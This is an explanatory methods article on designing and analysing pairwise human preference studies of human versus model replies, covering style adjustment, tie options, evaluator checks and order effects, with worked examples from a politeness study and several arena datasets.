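If the responses can't be changed, the analyst can try to allow for style when calculating the result. The usual way is to add differences in style to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = s_A - s_B + \sum_f \gamma_f z_f$$

As before, $p$ is the chance that an evaluator picks response A, and $s_A$ and $s_B$ are scores, but here each source has one score. The new term is a sum over the features $f$ that the analyst has measured, such as length or the number of bold passages. For each feature, $z_f$ is response A's value minus response B's, divided by the standard deviation of that difference across all pairs. The coefficient $\gamma_f$ is the change in the log-odds of picking A when the difference increases by one standard deviation, with the scores and the other features held fixed.

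Coefficients are easier to read as odds. If $\gamma$ for bold text is 0.174, one standard deviation more bold text multiplies a response's odds of winning by $e^{0.174}$, or about 1.19, which researchers would report as 19% higher win odds. Between two equally good sources, this would raise the response's share of the choices by only 4.3 percentage points, from 50% to 54.3%.

The software estimates the scores and coefficients together, and it can separate them only because style varies from pair to pair. Suppose evaluators choose a model's reply 70% of the time when it is twice as long as the human reply, and 60% of the time when the lengths are equal. The gap between the sources' scores is based on the 60%, and the length coefficient accounts for the increase to 70%. If the model's replies are always longer, no pairs have equal length, so the software still produces an adjusted score, but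 only by extending a trend beyond the data.

Standardising a style variable can undo the adjustment for style in a human–model study. Standardising usually means subtracting the variable's average and then dividing by its standard deviation. Subtracting the average is harmless in an arena, a website where visitors compare pairs of anonymous models, because each model appears equally often as A and as B and the average difference is close to zero. In a human–model study, the model may always be A. The analyst then wants to adjust for the average difference in length, and subtracting it leaves its effect in the score.

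### What 137,000 French votes show

The largest recent test of such a model uses votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. A visitor writes a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one or declares a tie. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (*What Wins a Vote?*, 2026) dropped the ties and analysed how formatting was related to 137,113 votes on 116 models. They then added length and several measures of language, using the 127,092 votes that had all these measures. The table shows how the odds of winning change when each feature increases by one standard deviation.

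| Feature | Each formatting feature alone | All formatting features together | With length and language added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | – | – | +16.8% |

Most of the numbers shrink from left to right because the features tend to occur together. An answer with headers usually has bold text and lists as well, so when a model includes only headers, their estimate also includes the effect of everything that accompanies them. Using fewer votes does not explain the fall for bold text in the last column, because bold was worth 20.4% on the same 127,092 votes before the researchers added length and language.

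Variety of vocabulary is the average share of different words in each stretch of 50 words. It has the largest coefficient in the last column and is almost unrelated to length. Showing the responses as plain text would not remove differences in variety between them. Zilinskas and colleagues avoid calling it richness because an answer full of technical terms also scores highly.

Which models use which style also matters. The estimated effect of bold text was 29.1% when the researchers left out the models' scores and 11.0% when they included them. Models that use a lot of bold tend to win for other reasons as well, so simply counting how often the bolder answer won would exaggerate the effect.

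Adjusting for all these features moved 36 of the 116 models by ten places or more, including gpt-oss-120b, which fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3, which rose 43. To test whether the new ranking was more accurate, Zilinskas and colleagues compared both rankings with tests of ability that don't depend on people's preferences. One was an index from the research group Epoch AI, which covered 38 of the models. Its rank correlation with the original ranking was 0.72, which fell to 0.70 after adjustment for formatting and to 0.64 after adjustment for everything. On six other tests, adjusting for formatting also lowered the correlation slightly, but the differences were all small enough to be chance.

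So there is no evidence that the adjusted ranking is a better guide to ability, and it might be a slightly worse one. The check is incomplete, though, because Epoch AI's index doesn't include GPT-5.3, one of the models that moved most.

In the full analysis, bold text raised the odds of winning by 15.8% when people voted after one exchange, but by only 3.1% when they voted after a longer conversation. Perhaps people rely less on appearance when they have more information. But visitors chose whether to continue, and those who did may have asked different questions or read more carefully. If the first explanation is right, style is more likely to affect choices in studies that show a single reply to each prompt, such as Zhao and Hawkins's.

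### How much length counts

The weight people give to style varies between studies, and even between rounds of the same study. RSI Arena had two rounds of voting. After the first, the AI agents received the votes on their models and had three days to improve the models before visitors compared the new versions. Huang and colleagues estimated style coefficients separately for each round, and also listed the coefficients that Arena.ai, the best-known arena, published in 2024.

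| Feature | RSI Arena, round 1 | RSI Arena, round 2 | Arena.ai, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.169 | 0.394 | 0.249 |
| List items | 0.294 | 0.222 | 0.031 |
| Bold passages | 0.223 | −0.007 | 0.019 |

If two models were equally good, people would choose a response that was one standard deviation longer about 54% of the time in round 1 of RSI Arena, 60% in round 2 and 56% on Arena.ai. The intervals for the two RSI Arena length coefficients overlap (−0.04 to 0.37 in round 1 and 0.24 to 0.56 in round 2), so some of the difference between rounds may be chance. The rounds also used different models and questions.

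These coefficients can't be compared directly with the French percentages, because Zilinskas and colleagues used the raw difference between two responses, while Huang and colleagues divided the difference by the total of the two. Under the second method, 300 words against 100 gives 0.5, but 1,100 against 900 gives only 0.1, although the gap is 200 words in both cases. The second method seems closer to how people notice length, since 200 extra words stand out less in a long answer.

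The interval for round 1 includes zero, even though the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes in that round. The longer answers also had more lists and bold text and often came from better models, and 795 votes are too few to separate the effect of length precisely from the effects of these other differences. A human–model study with 624 choices would have much the same difficulty. Arena.ai's coefficients come from far more votes, but borrowing them would not solve the problem, because the table suggests that they may be wrong for other evaluators and responses.

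The influence of style may also depend on who is judging. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained programs to predict which of two responses people prefer, then compared the predictions with people's actual choices. Controlling for length and formatting changed the results substantially for Chatbot Arena (now Arena.ai), where visitors to the site made the choices, but hardly at all for HelpSteer2, where trained annotators followed written guidelines. The researchers suggest that strict quality control explains the difference. The two datasets also contain different responses, which may account for some of it, but the finding gives some reason to hope that careful instructions can reduce the influence of style and the need to adjust for it statistically.

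### Bias to remove, or part of quality?

Researchers disagree about whether to adjust for style. Those in favour can argue that style is easy to manipulate. If people vote for bold text, a developer can improve a model's ranking by training it to use more bold, without making its answers more accurate or helpful. Zilinskas and colleagues raise this worry about arenas. A politeness study has a similar problem, because a model that pads its praise might seem more tactful than it is.

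An argument against adjusting for style is that good answers often differ in style from bad ones. A longer answer, for example, may be longer because it is more complete. In the first round of RSI Arena, the model trained by an agent running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave a median answer of 61 tokens, or roughly 45 words, and came last. After receiving the votes, the agent trained it to write a median of 508 tokens. The model's rating rose from 207 points below the reference model, NVIDIA's own trained version, to 35 points below. Both figures are adjusted for style, so the new answers were probably better in ways that a simple term for length doesn't capture.

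In the French votes, code blocks were associated with 13.1% higher odds of winning when the prompt asked for code and 6.1% lower odds when it asked for writing. This looks like a sensible preference for formatting where it helps. Bold text was associated with higher odds in eight of nine kinds of task, which looks more like a general liking for bold. These results are only suggestive because the researchers sorted the tasks with a rough set of keywords that they had not validated.

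Votes alone can't settle the dispute. Suppose that $\beta$ is the effect of length itself, for two responses with the same content, and that $\delta$ is the value evaluators place on the extra content that longer responses tend to have. If the analyst measures length but not content, the estimated coefficient is approximately

$$\gamma_{\text{length}} = \beta + \delta$$

The adjustment removes all of $\gamma$, including $\delta$, which is real quality. In the politeness study, the 66% share corresponds to a gap of 0.66. Suppose, using invented figures, that the models' replies are on average one standard deviation longer than the human ones and that $\gamma$ is 0.4. The adjusted gap is then 0.26, or a share of 56%. If the extra words are padding, 56% is the fairer figure. If they include the comment to Jenny that the rhythm and flow could use some improvement, the adjustment has removed a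 good reason for choosing the model's reply.

Models that use more formatting have higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. Zilinskas and colleagues tried several checks and found the results consistent with two explanations, that formatting wins votes unfairly and that better models organise their answers better. They conclude that only an experiment that varies presentation while keeping content fixed could separate the two.

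Adjusting for style also changes what a result measures, because an adjusted result estimates what people would choose if the responses had the same length and formatting. In the second round of RSI Arena, the model trained by GPT-6 Astra had an adjusted rating of 1,061 and NVIDIA's had 1,054, which is effectively a draw. But when Huang and colleagues ran extra comparisons between the leading models, NVIDIA's won 39 of its 65 comparisons with the Astra-trained model and lost 18. Someone deciding which of the two to offer users should consider those 39 wins, because users will see the responses with their original length and formatting.

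Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings and stating what the adjustment removes. The same practice suits a human–model study if the researcher selects the features before seeing the participants' choices. Otherwise, the researcher could easily keep adding features until the model's advantage disappeared, or stop before it did.

In the politeness study, a simple first check would be to look only at pairs in which the human reply is at least as long as the model's. If the models' share stayed near 66%, length would be unlikely to explain their advantage. If it fell to about 50%, someone would have to read the longer replies to see whether the extra words gave Jenny anything useful.

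## Wording the question, setting the answer options and recruiting evaluators

Whether the extra words in a long reply are useful depends on what the user wants, and evaluators have to guess this if the question is unclear. Different questions about the same two replies can therefore produce different winners. The result also depends on the answer options and on who the evaluators are.

### What the question asks people to judge

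Suppose Karen gave Jenny's poem one heart and wants to make Jenny feel good. An evaluator sees a kind but vague reply, "I can tell how much this poem means to you, keep writing!", and a blunt but informative one, "The rhythm falls apart in the second verse and the ending is a cliché."

| Question | Likely winner | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Which would Karen be more likely to say? | The kind reply | Karen wants Jenny to feel good |
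| Which is more accurate about Karen's opinion? | The blunt reply | One heart means that Karen didn't like the poem much |
| Which do you prefer? | Either | Some evaluators will imagine being Jenny, and others will judge the replies as onlookers |

If Karen wanted to be informative instead, people would probably choose the blunt reply on the first question too, but their answer to the accuracy question wouldn't change. So a study of whether replies suit the speaker's goal can't ask about accuracy. People would choose the blunt reply whether it was the aligned or the misaligned response, so with balanced roles they would choose the aligned response about 50% of the time, however well the writers had adapted.

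The published descriptions of the politeness study don't give the exact question evaluators were asked. Zhao and Hawkins write that evaluators "indicated which of a pair of responses they preferred". Their shorter paper on the same study, *Polite Speech Generation in Humans and Language Models*, uses the same phrase, and Zhao's 2026 master's thesis doesn't give the wording either. Zhao and Hawkins's diagram of the study shows the question "What would John be most likely to say?", but this was for the people and models who wrote the replies. It is unclear whether evaluators also saw it.

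This matters for the 66% preference for the models' replies. If evaluators simply chose the reply they preferred, they judged by a different standard from the writers. A participant who thinks an expert like Karen would be curt will write a curt reply, which evaluators may dislike even if it's a good prediction. The models had the same instruction but may have followed it less literally, because their training pushes them towards replies that people like. This is speculation, though the study's released data and code might at least settle how the question was worded. We can say that evaluators weren't just picking the more accurate reply, because the aligned share in the goal questions was well above 50%.

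There is some experimental evidence that wording alone can change choices, although it comes from comparisons of simulated driving rather than writing. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare short drives by a simulated vehicle. The vehicle lost one point for every move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its destination. A person can judge a drive by the points it collected or by how close its decisions came to the best possible ones, and these standards sometimes favour different drives. In one experiment, the researchers changed only the question. Choices moved towards the standard each question was meant to encourage, but the change was statistically significant only for some standards in some settings. Training people to apply a standard worked better, but for one of the standards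 the training failed to carry over to a new task, perhaps because people were tired.

A careful researcher would therefore add instructions and a practice example from the same task rather than rely on one well-chosen word. The instructions shouldn't hint at the answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that remember facts about their users, participants chose the answer they would prefer to receive, and the instructions didn't suggest that more personal answers were better. Evaluators' beliefs about the study's purpose can also affect their choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people sometimes overrode their own judgment because they thought their answers would shape an AI system.

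Instructions can also rank the criteria. The annotators in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) had to put correctness first, and could consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only when two responses were otherwise tied. This sensibly limits the influence of style on factual questions, but it would undermine a study of politeness, where evaluators should be judging largely the wording.

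### Whether to allow a tie

Suppose that 100 evaluators compare replies A and B. Forty have no preference, 42 prefer A and 18 prefer B, so 70% of those with a preference favour A. If the study forces a choice and the 40 split evenly, 62 people choose A and 38 choose B.

| Answer format | A | B | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 62% | 38% | – |
| Tie option | 42% | 18% | 40% |
| Tie option, with ties dropped | 70% | 30% | – |

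A reader who sees that 62% of people chose A may conclude that most people prefer A, when only 42% do. The forced choices would look the same if 62% preferred A, 38% preferred B and nobody was indifferent.

*Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (2026), a study of how people compare cleaned-up recordings, avoids this confusion by reporting both the proportion of listeners who express any preference and the proportion choosing A minus the proportion choosing B. In the example above, the difference between A and B is 24 percentage points with or without a tie option, as long as the indifferent evaluators split evenly. The 60% who have a preference can only be measured if evaluators are allowed to choose a tie.

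The main argument for forcing a choice is that a tie option lets people avoid thinking. Someone who slightly prefers A may click "no preference" because working out why would take effort. People who feel indifferent may also lean one way without noticing, and a forced choice can reveal this. ISO 5495, the international standard for paired comparisons in sensory research, doesn't provide for a "no preference" answer, and HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset of choices between model responses, doesn't allow ties. The listening study did include a tie option. It describes the effects as debated but notes that a tie option tends to give more precise results.

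A rough calculation shows when forcing helps. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule of thumb for the number of choices that a study needs for a 90% chance of detecting a preference:

$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is how far the true share is from 50%, as a proportion. With a forced choice, A's share is 62%, so $\delta$ is 0.12 and the study needs about 183 evaluators who each choose once. With a tie option, A's share among people with a preference is 70%, so $\delta$ is 0.20 and the study needs 66 choices that aren't ties. Since 60% of evaluators have a preference, about 110 evaluators are enough.

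In this example, forcing a choice makes a real difference harder to detect, because the indifferent evaluators add only noise. It would be worthwhile only if these evaluators chose A more than about 59% of the time. Researchers can check this in a pilot study by offering a tie option, then asking everyone who uses it which reply they would choose if they had to.

The case against forcing a choice is stronger when people have no view at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), which is about the choices used to train models, distinguishes genuine preferences from three other kinds of answer. An evaluator may have no preference and answer only because the task requires it. She may form a preference on the spot from whatever stands out, such as an exclamation mark, and choose differently in another context. Or she may have misunderstood the question. The paper recommends excluding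 the first kind of answer or giving it less weight, redesigning the questions that produce the second, and fixing whatever caused the third. But researchers can't tell these cases apart from a single forced choice.

### What a draw tells us

When evaluators can declare a draw, most arena rating systems treat it as evidence that the two models are equally good and move their ratings closer together. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on three sets of arena votes, about 160,000 in total, of which 30–40% were draws.

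Researchers went through the votes in order, using the ratings so far to predict each result, then repeated the process without updating the ratings after draws. Skipping those updates improved the predictions by a relative 0.5% to 3% on average, depending on the rating system, even though draws were still among the results to predict. With Elo, a rating system from chess, accuracy on questions about images rose from 42.8% to 45.1%. Leaving out the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the improvement didn't come from using fewer votes.

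To find out where draws come from, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely for the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely for the most objective ones. If 35% of votes on other prompts were draws, about 48% of votes on the easiest prompts would be. The gap between the two models' ratings had little effect, except that draws were 4–11% less likely in the tenth of votes with the largest gaps. This is plausible because even two very unequal models can both answer an easy factual question correctly, such as what the capital of France is.

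Lee, however, found that ties were concentrated in pairs of closely matched models. Lee measured closeness by votes in direct comparisons of the two models, while Tang and colleagues used each model's overall rating. Lee also averaged over many prompts for each pair, which makes a weak pattern easier to see. Both results can be true. A tie is probably weak evidence that two models are equal and somewhat better evidence that the prompt didn't separate them.

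In a politeness study, ties might be common when Karen loved the poem, because both replies would praise it. An analyst should check whether ties are concentrated in such scenarios before concluding that people and models write equally good feedback.

### When both answers are reasonable

An evaluator may struggle to choose even though she isn't indifferent. If the question is "Which is better feedback for Jenny?", she may think the kind reply is better if feedback should encourage people, and the blunt one if feedback should help them improve. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this problem rating indeterminacy. They suggest asking for a response set, meaning every answer the evaluator considers reasonable. They also prove that researchers can't work out the response sets from forced choices alone unless the instructions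 specify what to do in such cases.

Guerdan and colleagues are mainly concerned with models that replace human evaluators. A person and a model may agree that two answers are reasonable but pick different ones when forced to choose, so they appear to disagree. The researchers compared eight models on 11 tasks, such as judging whether a comment is toxic. Models selected by their agreement with people's forced choices performed up to 30% worse than those selected using response sets, which include every answer a person considers reasonable. In the toxicity task, Mistral Small was the best model but ranked seventh when forced choices were used.

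These figures depend on assumptions, because the researchers had only forced choices from people. They constructed the human response sets by assuming various rates at which someone who chose one answer would also have accepted the other. The experiments show how misleading forced choices could be, but we don't know how often real evaluators would have accepted both answers.

The best solution is usually to rewrite the question so that it has one reasonable reading, as in "Which reply would help Jenny more when she revises the poem?" Where that isn't possible, Guerdan and colleagues recommend a tie option with clear instructions for when to use it. Separate options for "the replies are equally good" and "each is better in a different way" would be better still, since only the second points to a problem with the question.

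### Graded answers and "neither"

A graded question lets people say how strongly they prefer one response. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* could rate either response as much better or slightly better, or rate the two as about the same. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier ratings. They preferred the same response in 73.9% of cases where they had first rated it much better, but in only 58.6% where they had rated it slightly better. The researchers then used only the "much better" ratings to test their models.

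Ten people is a small group, and 58.6% is somewhat further from chance than it looks, because even a change from "slightly better" to "about the same" counted as inconsistent. Still, many slight preferences seem to be unstable, and a forced choice gives them the same weight as strong ones. But with graded options, one evaluator's "slightly" may be another's "much", and pairwise choices were supposed to avoid this problem with rating scales.

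A tie or a graded preference doesn't show whether both responses are bad. The guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset for training models, therefore include the answer "Neither response is valid". Evaluators may use it only for egregious failures, such as when neither response follows the instructions, and must otherwise state a preference. This restriction keeps them from using the option to avoid hard choices. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* offers "Both bad / cannot judge" as a single answer, so an analyst can't tell bad responses from unclear questions.

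The choice of format matters most when the models are close in quality. Popp, Keck and colleagues (2025), in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, compared six evaluation methods, including pairwise choices and direct ratings, on texts from four models. GPT-4 came first under every method, but the order of the other three varied considerably. Participants also reported trouble understanding the tasks and using the interfaces, which is a reason to test answer options before adding them.

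### Whom to recruit

The choice of evaluators depends on the question. Members of the public are the right people to judge which reply people would rather receive, but judging which reply gives better professional advice requires knowledge of the profession. In GDPval, for example, experts graded work from their own occupations. Experts would have added little to the politeness study because evaluators never saw Jenny's poem, so even a poetry expert couldn't have checked whether its rhythm needed improvement.

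Language and country matter in a study of politeness. Zhao and Hawkins used English-language scenarios, and about 75% of their evaluators were in the US and 25% in the UK. They found some differences between the politeness strategies of American and British writers, but call the finding preliminary because only 92 of the 624 human replies came from the UK. It would also be hard to compare American and British evaluators' choices, because around 39 British evaluators made about 156 choices between a person and a model, which gives a margin of error of at least eight percentage points. The 66% figure shouldn't be applied to speakers of other languages, such as Japanese, who may have different ideas about how to criticise a poem.

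Pay affects who takes part and how carefully they work. Zhao and Hawkins paid evaluators $15 an hour. If a study pays a fixed sum per questionnaire, people who skip the scenarios earn more per hour than people who read them. Timing a pilot study helps the researcher set a fair sum and notice anyone who finishes implausibly fast.

### Checking that evaluators understand and pay attention

A comprehension check tests whether people understand the materials, and an attention check tests whether they are reading them. In the politeness study, the people who wrote replies first answered three questions in which they matched a number of hearts to its meaning in words. Zhao and Hawkins don't report a comprehension or attention check for the evaluators, whose choices produced the 66%.

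Evaluators as a group clearly took account of the hearts when answering the rating questions. This offers some reassurance, but the results can't identify the individuals who didn't. If some evaluators clicked at random, the true preference would be stronger than 66%. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of 972 judgments, or about 16%, because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. If 16% of the choices in the politeness study were random, the share among everyone else would be only slightly higher, at about 69%.

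Evaluators who skip the scenario and pick whichever reply sounds nicer are a bigger problem, because their choices don't average out to 50%. To catch them, a researcher could ask how many hearts Karen gave the poem, or include a pair in which one reply is about a cake. Both checks have a clear right answer. An aligned–misaligned pair would be a bad attention check, because a careful reader may prefer the misaligned reply, and removing people who chose it would automatically raise the aligned share. For the same reason, the researcher should decide whom to exclude before looking at the preferences.

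### Evaluators who ask a model

An evaluator can also pass an attention check by giving the task to a language model. This would be especially harmful in a human–model comparison if models tend to choose model-written text. Suppose a fifth of evaluators used a model that chose the model-written reply 90% of the time, while the rest judged the replies themselves and chose it 60% of the time. The overall share would be 66%, the same as in the politeness study. There is no evidence that this happened in that study, but its published checks couldn't have detected it.

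*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate that up to 40% of workers on the platform Mechanical Turk used models to summarise texts. The rate for evaluators could be quite different, because the estimate is old and clicking on a reply takes less effort than writing a summary. Programs that detect AI-written text can't catch evaluators who use models to choose, because evaluators submit clicks rather than text.

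Zhang and colleagues instead measure whether an evaluator agrees with other people more than a model's answers can explain. The researcher first has a model answer every question, then groups the pairs by the model's choice. Within a group, an evaluator's score is how often her answer matches a random colleague's on the same pair, minus how often their answers match on two different pairs. Suppose that other evaluators chose the first reply in 70% of the pairs where the model did. Someone who copies the model always chooses the first reply in these pairs, so both rates are 70% and her score is zero.

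An attentive evaluator may also choose the first reply 70% of the time. If she and her colleague judged different pairs, they would agree 58% of the time by chance. They should agree more often when judging the same pair, because both will sometimes notice that the second reply is better. If they agree 75% of the time, her score is 0.17.

In tests with simulated cheats, this method was more reliable than the alternatives across different mixtures of honest and dishonest workers. It is less suited to workers who combine their own judgment with a model's, and it depends on the researcher's model giving answers similar to those of the model the cheat used. It could also give a low score to an honest person with unusual tastes. It needs many people to answer the same questions, but the politeness study had only about three evaluators per scenario.

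A small study could use a cruder check and look for anyone who agrees with a popular model on every question. An honest evaluator who agrees with the model 70% of the time, independently on each question, has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching it on all 20 questions. But a cheat could escape this check by changing a few answers.

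## Ordering the two options

Even an evaluator who reads carefully and does her own work may favour the reply she read first or last. Researchers can vary which reply comes first so that this habit doesn't favour either people or models, but it still adds noise, and the amount depends on how strong the habit is.

### How strong the effect is in people

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described the best-known example, a supposed consumer survey in which passers-by compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

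Asking evaluators whether the order influenced them is therefore a weak check. But the size of the effect may not carry over to pairs of replies, because the shoppers chose among four items instead of two, with no real difference between them. Position should matter much less when one reply is kind and the other is blunt.

The gap is far smaller in a large set of comparisons between model responses from *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), in which three to five annotators compared each pair. Their combined answers favored the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, and averaged out to no preference in the other 22%. Without those no-preference pairs, the second response won about 53% of the time.

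Wang and colleagues suggest that annotators may be more impressed by what they read last, or that stronger models may have supplied more of the second responses. The annotators also scored each response for helpfulness, and the second response scored higher in 39.3% of pairs, against 33.9% for the first. We would expect this similar gap if the second responses were better, but it doesn't rule out a position effect, because the annotators could see both responses when scoring them.

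Most of the gap in preferences came from pairs where the annotators preferred one response only slightly (18.5% for the second, 14.8% for the first). Position might well affect close choices like these, but so might a small difference in quality. If the order within each pair had been random, stronger models would have been equally likely to supply the first or second response, and their strength couldn't have explained the gap.

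A more direct test is to show the same person both orders. Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) did this with 75 experienced Mechanical Turk workers in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*. Each worker judged 15 pairs of answers to one question, seeing each pair once in each order. On average, workers chose the same position both times in 20% of pairs, which means they picked a different answer when the order was reversed.

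This 20% seems to cover only one of the two positions. For language models, Koo and colleagues counted repeated choices of the first answer separately from repeated choices of the last, but for people they report only the "worst performance". The total for both positions could be as high as 40%. Someone who clicked at random would pick the first answer both times in 25% of pairs and the second answer both times in another 25%, so the human figure is below chance.

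Ordinary inconsistency could produce the whole 20%. Suppose that position has no influence, and that a worker picks the better answer with probability $p$ each time she sees a pair. To pick the first answer both times, she has to choose the better answer when it comes first and the worse answer when the order is reversed. The probability of this is

$$p(1-p)$$

which is 20% when $p$ is about 72%. She would also pick the second answer both times in 20% of pairs. To detect a position effect, we need to know whether the two figures differ. If workers stuck to the first position in 20% of pairs and to the second in 5%, the effect would be substantial. If both figures were 20%, there would be no overall lean towards either side. The published number is compatible with either.

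The workers also saw both versions of each pair in one sitting. Some may have recognised a pair and repeated their earlier choice, which would make them look less influenced by position than they were.

The largest dataset, the French votes from Compar:IA, doesn't settle whether position affects people's choices. Zilinskas and colleagues found that model A won 49.94% of the time, a difference from 50% that is easily small enough to be chance. But they also describe the result as consistent with the "balanced construction" of the published data. If the people who prepared the data evened out how often A and B won, A's share would be close to 50% however visitors had voted. Even with untouched data, a share of 50% would show only that there was no overall lean, since half of the visitors could have been favouring the left and half the right.

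None of these studies gives a reliable figure for how much order affects people comparing two short replies. HelpSteer2-Preference suggests that the overall lean toward one position may be only a few percentage points when annotators are careful. Researchers can't assume it will be small, because it can be very large when people have a reason to stop after the first option.

### When the first option is good enough

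*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected choices from programmers at work. Its free code editor extension suggests two ways to continue the code, one above the other, each from a different model. The programmer presses Tab to accept the top suggestion or Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one, or ignores both and keeps typing. Over three months, 1,642 people made 11,604 choices. They took the top suggestion 86% of the time, even though the software put the two in random order.

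The easier keystroke, Tab rather than Shift+Tab, may not explain why people chose the first suggestion. They took a median of 6 seconds to accept it, which seems too long for a reflex, and 9 seconds to accept the second. People who chose the second took longer when the two suggestions were more alike, as we would expect if they were comparing them. Those who chose the first showed no such pattern.

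Chi and colleagues interpret the overall median of 7 seconds as a sign that people considered both suggestions. The more detailed timings make it look more likely that many people read the first suggestion, found it good enough and moved on. That would be sensible for a programmer, who wants code that works and gains little from finding out whether the other suggestion is slightly better.

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models predict programmers' preferences. The researchers kept only the cases in which the programmer had accepted the second suggestion, because someone who passes over the first has probably looked at both. Given how often programmers accepted the second suggestion in the original data, this rule discards about six out of every seven choices. It would also give a perfect score to any model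 that always picked the second suggestion. The researchers therefore also showed the models each pair in the reverse order, and calculated a separate accuracy score that leaves out any prediction that changed with the order.

Evaluators in a politeness study have less reason to stop after the first reply, because their whole task is to compare the replies and each is only a sentence or two. But skipping the second reply still saves them time. A researcher can make this less tempting by giving both replies equally convenient buttons and fitting them on the screen without scrolling. Koo and colleagues went further and told workers to open each answer with a double click before choosing, which makes an answer harder to overlook but doesn't ensure that anyone reads it.

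### Four ways to order a pair

Suppose, using invented figures, that evaluators choose whichever reply comes first in a fifth of comparisons and choose the model's reply in 75% of the rest. The table shows the result a researcher would get under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | What evaluators see | Expected share for the model | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | The model's reply always comes first | 80% | Position and source change together |
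| Randomisation | Chance decides the order of each pair | 70% | The order may be lopsided for a single scenario |
| Counterbalancing across evaluators | Half of the evaluators see a pair in each order | 70% | Each pair needs an even number of evaluators |
| Both orders for each evaluator | Everyone sees each pair twice | 70% | Evaluators may remember their first choice |

With a fixed order, the result depends on an arbitrary decision about which reply comes first. If the human reply always came first, the model's share would be 60% instead of 80%. Collecting more choices would make the figure more precise but would not correct it. A fixed order also makes it easier for evaluators to act on a guess about the source. An evaluator who decides after two scenarios that a chatbot writes everything on the left can choose by side from then on.

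Randomising the order takes one line of code and solves most of this problem. Zhao and Hawkins did this for their 624 choices between a human reply and a model's reply, three for each of 208 scenarios. With a random order, the model's reply has a one in eight chance of coming first all three times and the same chance of coming second all three times. We should expect it to be in the same position for all three evaluators in a quarter of the scenarios, or about 52.

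Across 624 choices, random ordering will usually put the model's reply first between 46% and 54% of the time. Based on the figures behind the table, an imbalance of that size moves the overall share by less than one percentage point, because scenarios where the model's reply comes first too often are mostly offset by scenarios where it comes second too often.

The effect of order does not cancel out within a single scenario. Suppose a researcher lists the scenarios in which at least two of the three evaluators preferred the human reply, to learn what people do better than models. A scenario has about a 10% chance of making the list if the model's reply came first all three times, and a 35% chance if the human reply did. The researcher may then look for special tact in human replies that were preferred mainly because they came first.

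Counterbalancing avoids this by assigning the orders deliberately. Three choices per scenario can't be split evenly, so the model's reply could come first twice in half of the scenarios and once in the other half. An even split within each scenario would need a fourth choice, which would have required 208 evaluators instead of 156.

Random ordering can also be unbalanced for a single evaluator. With a random order in four scenarios each, about 20 of the 156 evaluators in the politeness study would have seen the model's reply on the same side every time. Any of them who always clicked left would have chosen the same source all four times. A researcher can prevent this by putting the model's reply on the left in two of each evaluator's four scenarios, chosen at random. Anyone who always clicks left then chooses each source twice. The two scenarios should vary from person to person, since strict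 alternation would be easy to notice.

In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) counterbalanced the order of each pair. Participants read two arguments for banning single-use plastics and chose the more persuasive one. The survey had 50 pairs and ten versions, with ten pairs in each version. Every pair appeared in exactly two versions, once in each order. The researchers recruited 310 people and analysed the answers of 288, which gives about 58 choices per pair. If the versions had similar numbers of participants, about 29 people saw each pair in each order.

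With 58 choices, randomising the order would have worked nearly as well as counterbalancing. Each order would usually have appeared in 22 to 36 of the choices, and the chance of everyone seeing the same order would have been negligible. Counterbalancing is generally more important when fewer people judge each item. It helps far more in a study like Zhao and Hawkins's, which has three choices per scenario.

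The switched versions also let researchers check for a position effect, where people choose an argument more often when it comes first. This check is weak for a single pair because different people saw the two orders, and with 29 in each group, a gap of 25 percentage points could be chance. The two groups may also have seen different pairs beforehand, and earlier questions can affect later answers. The average over all 50 pairs would be much more informative. Bamberger and colleagues had good reason to balance the order. Two participants who judged the same pair agreed only 56% of the time, so many of their preferences were probably weak enough for position to change.

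Showing each evaluator both orders removes differences between people from the comparison, but doubles the number of questions. Evaluators are also more likely to remember short replies. Someone who has just read "You are talented" will recognise it a minute later, and may repeat their choice to seem consistent. Putting other scenarios between the two versions would help a little.

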